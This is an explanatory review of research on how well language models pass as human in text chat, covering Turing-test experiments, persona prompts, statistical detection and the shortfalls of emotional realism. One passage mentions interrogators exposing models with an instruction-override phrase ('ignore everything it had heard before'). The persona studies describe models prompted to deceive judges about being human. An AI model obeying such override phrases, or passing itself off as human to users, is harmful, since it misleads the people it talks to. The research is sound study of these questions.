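# How Closely Language Models Simulate Human Conversation, and Where Their Emotional Realism Falls Short

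## What it means to simulate a conversation, and how likeness is measured

A language model is a computer program that estimates what text is likely to follow a given passage. Simulating a conversation means having the model write the words of one speaker, or of every speaker, so that the result resembles what people would have written. Researchers often do this to get conversations they cannot easily collect. Counselling transcripts, for example, are private and expensive, and *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers instead use generated sessions as training data for support chatbots, as practice patients for trainee counsellors and as test material for other systems. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that social scientists have begun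 to use models as stand-ins for human participants. All of these uses assume that the generated conversation is close to a human one, but how close it is depends on what is compared and how.

### How a model produces a turn

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the steps:

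P(reply) = P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c, w₁) × P(w₃ | c, w₁, w₂) × …

Here c is the conversation so far and w₁, w₂, w₃ are the successive tokens of the reply. The model picks each token partly at random, so the same opening can lead to different replies on different runs.

The probabilities come from pre-training, in which developers run the model over a very large collection of books, articles, code and forum threads and adjust its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The result is a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, points out that to predict well how an argument on a web forum will continue, a model needs some representation of the people arguing, including their goals, tempers and writing habits. The paper compares a base model to an author who has to work out the psychology of the characters.

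A base model continues whatever document it receives. To turn it into a conversation partner, developers format the input as a transcript with labelled turns for a user and an assistant, and the model writes the assistant's next turn. They then produce an instruction-tuned model by training it further on such transcripts, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and discouraging harmful ones. *The Assistant Axis*, a 2026 paper on the model's default assistant character, lists the usual methods: training on curated example conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training against a written specification. Marks and colleagues describe the assistant that results as still a character the model simulates, though a more sharply defined one, but they are unsure how complete this description is.

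If the assistant is one of many characters a model can play, an instruction can make the model play a different one. A persona prompt tells a model what kind of person to play and how that person writes. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. Judges took the model for the human in 73 per cent of games with this prompt, and in 36 per cent when it was told only to seem human. How human a model seems therefore depends on both the model and its prompt.

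### Fluency and emotional realism

Textual fluency means writing messages that are grammatical, relevant and plausible as the words of a person. Emotional realism is how closely the emotion expressed in a conversation matches that of real people in kind, strength, timing and response to the other speaker. A reader can check fluency more or less one message at a time, but needs several messages to judge the timing of emotion and how it responds to the other speaker.

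In an invented exchange, a language model plays a woman who texts a friend that her landlord has sold the flat, that she has six weeks to get out and that she feels sick about it. The friend writes back, "omg no. have you looked at anything yet?" She answers, "not yet lol, but honestly i feel so much better now, could be a fresh start." A judge would have little reason to suspect a machine, because the spelling is casual, the answer fits the question, and people do say such things. But her dread has turned into optimism within one reply, and nothing in the friend's message could have caused the change. The friend offered neither comfort nor help, just a question that a frightened person might have found irritating. A real tenant would more likely have stayed anxious for a while, or snapped at the friend, or cheered up and then felt worse again.

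A speaker's emotional trajectory is the course of their expressed emotion from the start of a conversation to its end. Turn-by-turn responsiveness is how much a speaker's next emotional state depends on what the other person has just said. The woman's trajectory ends somewhere believable, but she gets there too fast and for no reason. Similarly, Gong and colleagues found that a direct jump from self-doubt to hope was among the most frequent emotional transitions in two of the generated counselling datasets they examined.

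Some researchers use "emotional realism" more narrowly. *EmoPatient*, a 2026 paper on a simulated patient for palliative-care training, scores emotional realism by how strongly the patient shows shock, fear, breakdown and mixed feelings. One score per dialogue gives little information about when each emotion appeared or what triggered it.

### Being fooled, matching, and feeling

Three separate questions are easy to confuse: whether people believe a conversation is human, whether its text statistically matches human text, and whether the model feels anything.

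Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, show that a machine's text can often fool people even when it differs measurably from human text. A judge may fail to tell machine from person because the texts carry no trace of their source, which the paper calls a failure of encoding, or because the judge overlooks the traces, a failure of readout. To distinguish the two, the researchers collected answers from people and from GPT-5 to questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding, and made 120 pairs. Each of 1,920 people saw one pair and had to pick out either the human answer or the AI one. They did only a little better than guessing. On a scale where 0 is guessing, their sensitivity was 0.27 when they looked for the human answer and 0.77 when they looked for the AI's. GPT-5 scored about 2 as a judge, and a simple statistical model using features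 such as length, typing errors and punctuation separated the two sources with 92.5 per cent accuracy. The texts did carry traces of their source, so people's difficulty was mostly a failure of readout. However, these were single written answers, and nobody had told GPT-5 to write like a person. A persona prompt might remove some of the traces, and a long chat might add others.

Whether a model feels anything is a separate question, which research on conversational likeness does not address. Marks and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude models express distress when users keep making harmful requests, and that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon. They know of nothing in Claude's later training that would directly reward such expressions. They suggest instead that the model predicts what a human in the assistant's position would express. This explanation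 does not assume that the model feels anything, but it does not rule that out. Judges' verdicts and text statistics cannot settle the question, because the same text would produce the same results whether or not the model felt anything.

### Turing's game and ELIZA

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator questions a man and a woman, who sit apart from the interrogator, and must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Both type their answers so that their voices don't give them away. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

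That comparison is Turing's criterion. Later in the paper he predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) stress in *Who are you?* that the five minutes and the 70 per cent are part of the prediction, not the criterion. A machine that misled three interrogators in ten would therefore have fulfilled the prediction, but it would have met the criterion only if the man had misled no more than that.

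Turing assumed that the machine's best strategy was to answer as a person naturally would, mistakes included. In his sample dialogue, the respondent takes thirty seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gets a total 100 too low.

Most researchers now leave out the man and the woman from Turing's original game. In a three-party Turing test, a judge, or interrogator, chats with two hidden witnesses at the same time, one human and one machine, and must say which is the human. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks it as the human. Random guessing would give a win rate of 50 per cent.

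Sixteen years after Turing's paper, Joseph Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) described a simple program that held typed conversations. ELIZA searched each sentence for a keyword, split the sentence according to a template and inserted a piece of it into a stock phrase. "I am very unhappy these days" could become "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" ELIZA produced expressions of sympathy in the same way. One rule looked for "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" or "sick" and put the word after "I am sorry to hear you are". Weizenbaum had the program imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats.

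Weizenbaum reported that some people were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He attributed this to the speakers themselves, who credited their partner with knowledge and insight and so kept their sense of being heard and understood. He gave no numbers, so this is an anecdote, but it is early evidence of how readily people find understanding and sympathy in very simple text. Jones and Bergen included a version of ELIZA in their own test to check whether the judges were paying attention, and the judges still picked it over a real person in 23 per cent of games.

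### What judges, classifiers and recordings can miss

Using human judges is the most direct way to measure whether a model fools people, and judges can adapt their questions as they go. But the result depends on who the judges are. *Cultural Competence in Context*, a 2026 study of a Turing test in Finland that a current model passed, attributes the model's advantage partly to its Finnish and partly to the judges' mistaken beliefs about what such a model could reproduce. Zhao and colleagues found that people still treated length as a sign of machine writing, a cue that had worked for GPT-4 but no longer worked for GPT-5.

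Short tests also leave little room for emotion to develop. Jones and Bergen's games had a median length of eight messages, whereas the human support chats in Gong and colleagues' study average about thirty. A feeling can hardly build, ease and return in eight messages, so a model may pass a test that barely examines how its expressed emotion changes. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* that strict alternation of turns also prevents participants from sending several messages in a row or interrupting themselves, as people do in conversation. They also warn against treating popularity as a measure of likeness, because users who vote for the better of two replies may prefer a model that is obviously not human.

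Some researchers use a language model as the judge. *MirrorBench* is a 2026 benchmark for user simulators, which are models that play the human side of a conversation, usually to test another system. It combines model judges with measures of word variety, because those measures alone miss tone, politeness and hesitation. Researchers need to check such judges against known cases. When Zhao and colleagues told GPT-4 to find the human answer, it chose the machine's more than half the time.

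Pagan and colleagues had nine models write replies to social media posts. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on equal numbers of human and machine replies, and tested whether it could tell them apart in replies left out of training. It did well above chance on every model, and base models were generally harder to detect than instruction-tuned ones.

The logic of such a score runs in one direction only. When half the texts are human and half are not, the best possible judge of a single text is right with probability

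½ + D/2

where D is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text: 0 if they have identical distributions, 1 if no text could have come from both. A classifier that is right 75 per cent of the time therefore shows that D is at least 0.5. One that scores 50 per cent may have met identical distributions, or it may just be a weak classifier.

Text can also be hard to detect without being emotionally accurate. Some of the models that did best against the classifier were among those that differed from people in the largest number of topical and emotional categories. The classifier judged each reply separately, so the order of a conversation could not affect its score, and it would miss a shift like the woman's sudden optimism about her flat.

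Comparison with recorded human conversations can take order into account, which makes it the main source of evidence on emotional realism. Researchers compute the same quantities for real and generated conversations and measure the difference. In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 21 recorded medical interviews, fed the clinicians' lines to ten models playing the patient, and compared the replies with the originals in meaning, connection to the question, wording and emotion. No model came closest in all four respects. All ten departed from human behaviour by sticking more closely to the clinician's last remark than the human patients had. However, the patients in the recordings were actors, and because the clinicians' lines came from the transcript, no clinician reacted to anything a model said.

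Researchers have to label emotions before they can compare them, and the labels are a weak point. Gong and colleagues used a language model to assign one of 38 emotions to each turn. On a sample of 705 turns, three models agreed substantially with one another (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.62 to 0.68), but this does not show whether people would choose the same labels. For human conversation, they mainly used a single collection of 1,300 English chats with trained peer supporters, which may differ considerably from, for example, a quarrel between siblings.

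Averages can also hide the gap between real and simulated conversations. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, another 2026 paper, found that synthetic conversations were broadly similar to real ones in mean emotional tone, but their emotion varied much less from turn to turn. In *Empath*, a 2026 study of crisis counselling, distress fell substantially in both real and generated chats, but in the generated ones it stayed high for longer or changed more abruptly, depending on the generation method. A comparison of only the first and last messages could have missed these differences.

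## How often people mistake a language model for a person in text chat

Much of the evidence on live text chat comes from experiments that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran at the University of California San Diego. In their first experiments, an interrogator talked to one hidden partner and decided whether it was a person. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports results from a public online version of this game. Players judged OpenAI's GPT-4, with its best prompt, to be human in 49.7 per cent of games, compared with 66 per cent for real people, 22 per cent for ELIZA and 20 per cent for the older GPT-3.5. In a randomised follow-up, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), the figures were 54 per cent for GPT-4, 67 per cent for people and 22 per cent for ELIZA.

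These figures are hard to interpret because the interrogators also mistook about one in three real people for a machine. At 54 per cent, GPT-4 passed in the sense that interrogators did no better than chance at identifying it as a machine, but they still judged it human 13 percentage points less often than they did real people. An interrogator in a two-party game also doesn't know how often to expect a machine, and one who tends to trust strangers can answer "human" every time.

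The three-party format removes both problems because the interrogator knows that exactly one witness is human and can compare the two directly. This should make the machine harder to mistake for a person, and in three-party tests with older models, interrogators picked out the machine more than 90 per cent of the time.

### The three-party experiments

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, report in full the experiment in which interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 per cent of the time, and add a longer replication. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at their own university (average age 21) and 158 people (average age 39) through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness, and got no feedback between rounds.

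The interrogator saw a split screen that looked like an ordinary messaging app, with one conversation on each side. They wrote first, each party could send only one message at a time, and no message could exceed 300 characters. The program delayed the machine's replies based on the length of the messages, so that an instant answer would not reveal which witness was the machine. After at most five minutes, the interrogator chose the witness they thought was human, moved a slider to show how confident they were, and typed a reason. The final data contain 1,023 games.

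Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with two prompts. The plain prompt told the model it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator it was human. The persona prompt also told it to act as a young introvert who uses slang. Both prompts included the game's instructions, recent news and facts the human witnesses would know, such as the current psychology courses or the pay for the study. The baselines were ELIZA and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which received only the plain prompt. The table shows the share of games in which interrogators judged the machine, rather than the person, to be the human.

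| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Without the persona prompt, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA in either group, so people are not necessarily more likely to mistake a newer or more capable model for a person.

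The undergraduates correctly identified the human more often than the Prolific workers did, whichever machine they faced. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could draw on what they shared with the human witness, such as current slang and places to eat lunch on campus. The students still judged GPT-4.5 with the persona, rather than their fellow student, to be the human in more than two-thirds of games.

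The replication gave interrogators fifteen minutes and did not let them stop early. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt, together with LLaMa and ELIZA. In 396 games with 205 Prolific workers, interrogators mistook GPT-5 for the person in 59.3 per cent of its games, LLaMa in 55.6 per cent and ELIZA in 16.8 per cent. A typical conversation had 22 messages.

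### Testing a win rate against 50 per cent

If interrogators cannot tell the witnesses apart, each game works like the toss of a fair coin. Over n games the machine should win about n/2, and the number of wins will typically vary around that value by √n/2, the standard deviation. To test a result, researchers count how many standard deviations it lies from an even split:

z = (wins − n/2) / (√n/2)

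GPT-5 won 89 of its 150 games in the replication. An even split would be 75 wins and the standard deviation is √150/2, or 6.12, so z = (89 − 75)/6.12 = 2.29. A fair coin would land at least that far from an even split about 2 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen used a slightly different calculation and got 2.3 per cent, which rose to 5 per cent after they adjusted for running several tests. This is borderline evidence that interrogators tended to pick GPT-5 over the real person as the human. The evidence is far stronger for GPT-4.5, which won 111 of 147 games against Prolific workers (z = 6.2). A fair coin would produce a result that extreme less than once in a million tries. The formula assumes that all games are independent, but each interrogator played several, so the true uncertainty is probably a little larger.

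Jones and Bergen did not require a win rate above 50 per cent for a pass. A model passed if its win rate was not significantly below 50 per cent, which means that a pass can rest on the absence of evidence. LLaMa with the persona won 49 of 108 games against undergraduates, or 45 per cent, and counted as passing. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which is the range of true win rates reasonably compatible with the data, is approximately

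p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the observed win rate. For LLaMa it runs from 36 to 55 per cent. The students may have been guessing, but the same data would be unsurprising if they could find the human in 64 per cent of games.

ELIZA's poor results show that the design could detect a bad imitation, but it may still miss a small difference between machine and person. To show equivalence, researchers would have to decide beforehand how small a difference is too small to matter, and then show that the machine's true win rate lies within that margin. If they chose 40 to 60 per cent, the usual method would require the whole of a 90 per cent confidence interval to fall inside those limits. That would take at least 68 games even if the machine won exactly half of them, and many more to allow for an uneven result.

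Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73 per cent of games, which avoids the problem of absent evidence but raises another. The result suggests that they were telling the two witnesses apart but mislabelling them, since reversing every verdict would have made them right in 73 per cent of games. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that in this sense GPT-4.5 was distinguishable from people. They reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so one of two real people might regularly win too.

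### A pass in 36 games

The Finnish test shows how much depends on the size of a study. Otto Segersven and Pentti Henttonen had predicted that Finnish judges would beat chance, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written standard. *Cultural Competence in Context* reports that the judges did not beat chance against ChatGPT 5.2. Each of the 36 participants put written questions to a person and to the model, saw both answers side by side, and gave a final verdict after at least three questions. Seventeen were right, sixteen were wrong, and three counted as undecided because they had marked themselves as uncertain.

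Segersven and Henttonen scored these verdicts with an identification ratio, which is the number of correct verdicts minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the total. It is 1 if every judge is right, 0 at chance and −1 if every judge is wrong. The mean was 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.97, and the model passed because 0.03 does not differ significantly from zero. The 95 per cent confidence interval, however, is

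0.03 ± 2.03 × 0.97/√36

or −0.30 to 0.36. (The multiplier is 2.03 instead of 1.96 because the sample is small.) Dividing the undecided verdicts evenly, this means that the judges' true accuracy could lie anywhere between about 35 and 68 per cent. Jones and Bergen's interrogators were right in 64 per cent of games against GPT-4.5 with the plain prompt, which is inside that range. The Finnish judges may therefore have been guessing, or they may have been as good as interrogators facing a model with no persona at all.

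The judges also gave a verdict after every question, 178 in all, which narrows the range. The judges' individual averages had a mean of −0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.53, which gives an interval of −0.21 to 0.15, or an accuracy of roughly 40 to 58 per cent. This is fairly good evidence that judges could do little better than chance from a single pair of answers, but weaker evidence about what they could conclude from a whole conversation.

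The program helped the model by giving it the length of the human's answer and instructing it to write about the same amount, so judges could not identify it by length. Segersven and Henttonen point out that this also prevented judges from succeeding because of an artefact of the experiment. In an ordinary chat, a model would have to produce answers of a suitable length without this help.

### What interrogators asked, and what worked

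In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, interrogators mostly chatted. In 61 per cent of games they made small talk about the witness's day, job or other personal details. In half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19 per cent, checked whether it knew about things such as the weather or the game's interface in 13 per cent, and tested its knowledge or reasoning in 12 per cent. (A game could fall into several of these groups.)

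Interrogators were right most often when they said something bizarre, such as typing random letters, or used a known trick for overriding a model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore everything it had heard before. Few of them tried either approach. These approaches may work because they push a model away from the kinds of conversation it has learned to continue, or more skilful interrogators may have been more likely to think of them. Jones and Bergen cannot tell which, because they let interrogators choose their own strategies rather than assigning them at random.

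Questions about the weather and about human experience were among the least effective at telling models from people. People have written at great length about being in love or feeling the wind on their face, and models have learned from that writing, so they can describe these experiences too. A good answer to one of these questions is evidence of fluent writing, but not much evidence of emotional realism.

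The reason interrogators gave most often for their verdicts was linguistic style (27 per cent), such as a typing error or a "humanly" turn of phrase. The next most common was how the conversation went (23 per cent), for example that it flowed well or that a witness avoided questions. Many could only say they had a feeling. The pattern was similar in the 2023 public test, where 35 per cent of decisions rested mainly on style and 27 per cent on social and emotional traits. The reasons that most often accompanied a correct verdict were how a witness handled questions, such as always asking one back, and whether it lacked knowledge that any AI would have.

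The Finnish judges also relied on style, basing 33 per cent of their single-question verdicts on language. These verdicts were wrong considerably more often than right (identification ratio −0.35). Verdicts based on a respondent's memories, tastes or feelings did slightly better than chance (0.14). Verdicts based on what the judge knew about language models scored 0.29, but there were only 24 of them, so this could be luck. The two researchers who sorted the verdicts into these groups agreed only moderately at first, so the boundaries between groups are rough.

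In one exchange, the judge asked what advice the respondents would give themselves at the age of ten. One respondent wrote, in colloquial Finnish with a comma missing, not to worry so much about what others think. The other, in tidier prose, recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at eighteen. The judge chose the first as the human because of the missing comma and the colloquial verb form. Judges gave colloquial language as a reason in 23 verdicts, always as a sign of a human. They were right in 2 of those verdicts, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6.

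### Why a casual, fallible persona wins

Jones and Bergen argue that interrogators, who cannot measure how human a witness is, compare each witness with their own ideas of how people and AIs write. A machine can then be judged human over a real person by writing more like the interrogator expects a person to write, or less like the interrogator expects an AI to write.

Some interrogators who judged ELIZA to be human explained that the witness had been sarcastic, or that an AI would not be so rude. They expected an AI to resemble the polite, knowledgeable and eager assistants that companies sell, and ELIZA, a crude program from the 1960s, did not.

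The persona prompt deliberately makes a modern model depart from the same expectation. Instead of full, correct and helpful answers, the model gives short, slangy ones and plays someone who doesn't know everything. In UC San Diego's statement about the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models succeeded by making mistakes as a person would, not by displaying knowledge. Mistakes help because most people associate AI with correctness, which puts a person who types carefully and knows a lot at a disadvantage. The human witnesses had no instructions to play a character. Jones and Bergen suggest the witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had been told to pose as an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

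A reserved character may also help by giving the model fewer occasions to express an emotion at the wrong strength or the wrong moment, since people don't expect an introvert to tell a stranger much about their feelings within five minutes. This is a conjecture. Jones and Bergen did not test the parts of the persona separately, so their data don't show how much of the effect came from slang, brevity, ignorance or reserve.

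### Imitating a particular person

All these games test whether a model can pass as a person the interrogator doesn't know. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of individual personalities, points out that success with an invented character does not show that a model could imitate a real person. An invented introvert has no past the interrogator could check and no habits they already know.

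Wellyanto and colleagues tested the harder task of imitating a particular person in their Personal Imitation Game. An interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with two players, one of whom is someone the interrogator knows and the other an impostor claiming to be that person. The three discuss a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, so that the interrogator can't identify the impostor by asking about shared memories. The researchers first had groups of three friends play without any machine. Interrogators identified their friend in 17 of 30 rounds, not significantly better than guessing. Friends can evidently imitate each other well, at least on this topic and for ten minutes.

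The researchers then built a program to impersonate the paper's lead author. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro his personality test scores, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. For each reply, the program also retrieved relevant passages from 434,085 messages he had exchanged over about ten years. The interrogators were friends who had known him for two to thirteen years, and nobody told them that an AI might be playing.

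When the machine imitated the author and competed with a friend who was also pretending to be him, interrogators chose the machine in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the author himself, they chose the author in 13 of 20. Wellyanto and colleagues say these numbers are too small to conclude that the machine imitates him better than his friends do but not perfectly. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 about a third of the time, and one at least as uneven as 13 to 7 about a quarter of the time. To reach the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, the machine would have had to win 9 of the 10 rounds against the friend, and the author 15 of the 20 against the machine. For the rounds against the author, the 95 per cent confidence interval on the interrogators' accuracy runs from 43 to 82 per cent, so the machine may be as convincing as the author or much less so.

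The interviews after the games are more informative than the scores. The machine reproduced the author's style but overdid it. It used too many emojis, opened with "Yo bruh" three times in the same format, and used one of his favourite expressions early in a conversation, though he normally saved it for the end. It summarised what everyone had said and gave vague answers to direct questions. One friend called it incompetent and became suspicious when it let the insult pass, because the author would have pushed back. When another player mentioned New Orleans, where they had gone together for a bachelor party, the machine did not follow up.

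Several of these failures concern how a speaker responds to the previous message rather than word choice. The prompt may have caused some of them, since its instruction to stay on topic would discourage an argument. But the model also repeated itself despite an instruction not to. When the researchers asked the 20 friends directly afterwards, only 6 said they had suspected an AI.

The result seems to depend a good deal on who the interrogators are. In a related project, Wellyanto and colleagues' Individual Turing Test, people ranked possible replies by how likely a given person was to have written them. The available methods failed when the judges knew the person and did far better when the judges were strangers. In another project, IMPersona, judges who knew the person chatted with a single partner, and the best system passed 44.4 per cent of the time. It needed further training on the person's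 own messages and a structured memory to reach that rate.

### Objections and replies

Many critics say that five minutes is too short, but both models passed the fifteen-minute replication. The number of messages in a game also had no effect on accuracy. LLaMa and ELIZA were the only witnesses to appear in the same form at both lengths, and among Prolific workers both did worse in the longer games, with LLaMa falling from 65 to 56 per cent and ELIZA from 27 to 17. Neither drop alone is large enough to rule out chance, but both are in the direction the critics would expect. Jones and Bergen recommend tests of an hour or more, which would also give better evidence of whether a model could keep up a long deception. A conversation of 22 messages is also short for judging emotional realism.

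A second complaint is that the judges were students and paid volunteers with no training and nothing to gain from being right. In an online discussion of the experiment by Jones and Bergen, one commenter described identifying the human with two questions. The commenter asked how many words there were in the sentence "Hi, how many words are there in this sentence?" The machine answered eight and stuck to it. The person correctly answered nine and seemed puzzled at being asked again. Another commenter replied that Turing had written about an average interrogator and five minutes of questioning. That reply settles at most what should be called a "Turing test" and leaves open whether an expert would do better.

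The evidence on expertise is mixed. In the 2023 public test, people who knew more about language models and had played more games were more accurate. In the three-party experiments, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots made a consistent difference. Zhao and colleagues, whose participants judged single written answers, found that frequent chatbot users were better at picking out GPT-5's answer when asked to find the AI, but no better when asked to find the human. Nobody in Jones and Bergen's games learned whether their verdicts were right, so the results are weak evidence about what practice could achieve. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts, paying for accuracy and giving feedback. Researchers can also use language models as judges, as *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) does, but that doesn't measure whether people are fooled.

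Because the results depend on the prompt, one could object that the credit belongs to whoever wrote it. Jones and Bergen had tried five prompts and seven models in a preliminary study and kept the best combinations, so their win rates show how models perform with a well-chosen set-up rather than by default. They reply that every program, including ELIZA, needs some kind of instructions, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needs no prompt. They concede that the failure with the plain prompt is meaningful, because the models had been told to seem human and had plenty of background information but did not work out how to do it. In UC San Diego's statement, Bergen says the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes.

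The Finnish test suggests that this concession is out of date. Segersven and Henttonen described their experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to suggest a prompt. It proposed a Finn aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, leaves some sentences unfinished, forgets details, sometimes dodges a question, and avoids lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly approval. The researchers used this prompt unchanged except for the instruction about length. The model could therefore describe quite well what makes an AI recognisable, at least when asked for a prompt. The researchers did not test whether it would have written this way if told only to seem human.

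The oldest dispute about the Turing test is whether it measures intelligence. Turing held that if we cannot tell the machine from the person, we have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. Critics answer that people readily see a mind in very simple programs. They have some support in the fact that ELIZA was judged human 23 per cent of the time, particularly as GPT-4o, a far more capable system, did no better with the plain prompt. Interrogators also did little to test intelligence in the traditional sense, and they often took ignorance as a sign of humanity. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test now mainly measures humanlikeness.

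They add that a model cannot win through superficial tricks alone, because in a three-party game it has to seem more human than the person beside it. The Finnish verdicts cast doubt on this, since judges preferred the machine fifteen times and gave colloquial language as the reason. If judges rely on a superficial cue, a machine can beat a person by imitating that cue better than people naturally display it. The game measures humanlikeness as interrogators understand it, which overlaps only partly with how people write and respond.

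Some researchers object to judging AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a human. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a notice from a research centre at the University of Cambridge, summarises their article in *Science*. They may well be right about how to measure progress in AI, but the Turing test can still be used to find out whether people can tell whom they are talking to.

### Which models researchers have tested

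The models that have passed with human judges in three-party games are GPT-4.5, LLaMa-3.1-405B, GPT-5 and ChatGPT 5.2, all with a persona prompt. Generations are hard to compare because researchers usually change the prompt, the format and the judges along with the model. Zhao and colleagues kept the task constant and found that people were worse at distinguishing AI answers from human ones with GPT-5 than with GPT-4. Their sensitivity fell from 1.10 to 0.27 when they looked for the human answer, and from 1.36 to 0.77 when they looked for the AI's.

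Smaller models that anyone can download appear easier to spot. Di Maio and colleagues placed 17 people and 19 AI agents in chat rooms of four for three minutes at a time, then asked everyone which of the others were human. The agents ran on four open models, the largest of them OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. People wrote 5.3 words per message on average, less than a third as many as the agents, and made about twice as many spelling mistakes. The agents also sent most of the messages, so a talkative model could dominate a room and give the others more text to judge it by.

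The human judges' accuracy was 72 per cent, but it is unclear whether that figure counts whole answers or individual labels. Di Maio and colleagues say that an answer was correct only if it named all the humans in the room and nobody else. Guessing would then score 12.5 per cent, and 72 per cent would be excellent. However, they also report that only half of the participants whom these judges labelled human were human. If the 72 per cent counts individual labels, it is unimpressive, because a judge could have matched it by calling everybody a machine. That judge would make one error for each human present, and the total number of errors is the same when half of all "human" labels are wrong.

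*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, used 1,916 human judges in 72,191 short tests of 37 AI systems. Conversation was one of six tasks, which also included captioning images and estimating colours.

Nobody appears to have published a live chat test with human judges for the models of late 2026, such as GPT-6, the Claude 5 models or Gemini 4, and their predecessors' win rates are not a safe guide to how they would do. Newer models may imitate people better when told to, but their default style may be as recognisable as GPT-4o's was. Judges who talk to chatbots every day will also revise their ideas of how a machine writes, so a persona that was taken for human more often than real people were in 2025 may come to look like a typical bot.

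## What the wording still gives away

Interrogators who judge by style may have a wrong idea of how people write, and a persona prompt can exploit it. A classifier instead learns from labelled examples how human and machine text differ, including in ways no judge would think to look for. In November 2025, Pagan and colleagues used one to test whether models can write like real social media users, and they called their method a computational Turing test.

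### How the computational Turing test works

The researchers took posts from X, Bluesky and r/politics, a political forum on Reddit, and real users' replies to them. They prompted nine models to reply to the same posts in one sentence, imitating the user who had written the real reply. They compared 20 replies per user for 250 users from X, 492 from Reddit and 59 from Bluesky, where each "user" was a cluster of similar accounts.

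Anyone can download and run the nine models. Eight are small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and the ninth, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, has 70 billion. In the standard set-up, the prompt included a description of the user's interests and writing style, which ChatGPT-4o had written based on the user's earlier replies.

The researchers measured how easy the replies were to detect using a classifier based on BERT, an older language model often used to sort texts. The score is the classifier's accuracy on an equal mix of human and machine replies.

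To measure meaning, they used a program that turns each reply into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The likeness of two replies is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Two embeddings that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated texts score close to 0. Each generated reply was compared with the user's actual reply to the same post.

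Neither number shows which features mark a reply as machine-written, so the researchers also trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many simple decision rules, and measured how much it relied on each feature. They used features that a program can count or rate, such as the number of words, commas, hashtags and emojis, the variety of the vocabulary, how positive or negative the reply was, and a toxicity score (an automatic rating of how rude or abusive a text is). They also used a word-counting tool called Empath (unrelated to the crisis-counselling study of the same name) to compare human and machine replies in 194 categories, such as affection, politics and aggression. About ten of these comparisons would look significant by chance alone, and the researchers corrected for this.

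### What gave the replies away

With the standard prompt, BERT was right at least 85 per cent of the time for every model on every platform. The distance D between the human and machine replies was therefore at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, by the formula ½ + D/2. Replies written for X were the hardest to detect, and replies from base models were harder to detect than those from instruction-tuned ones.

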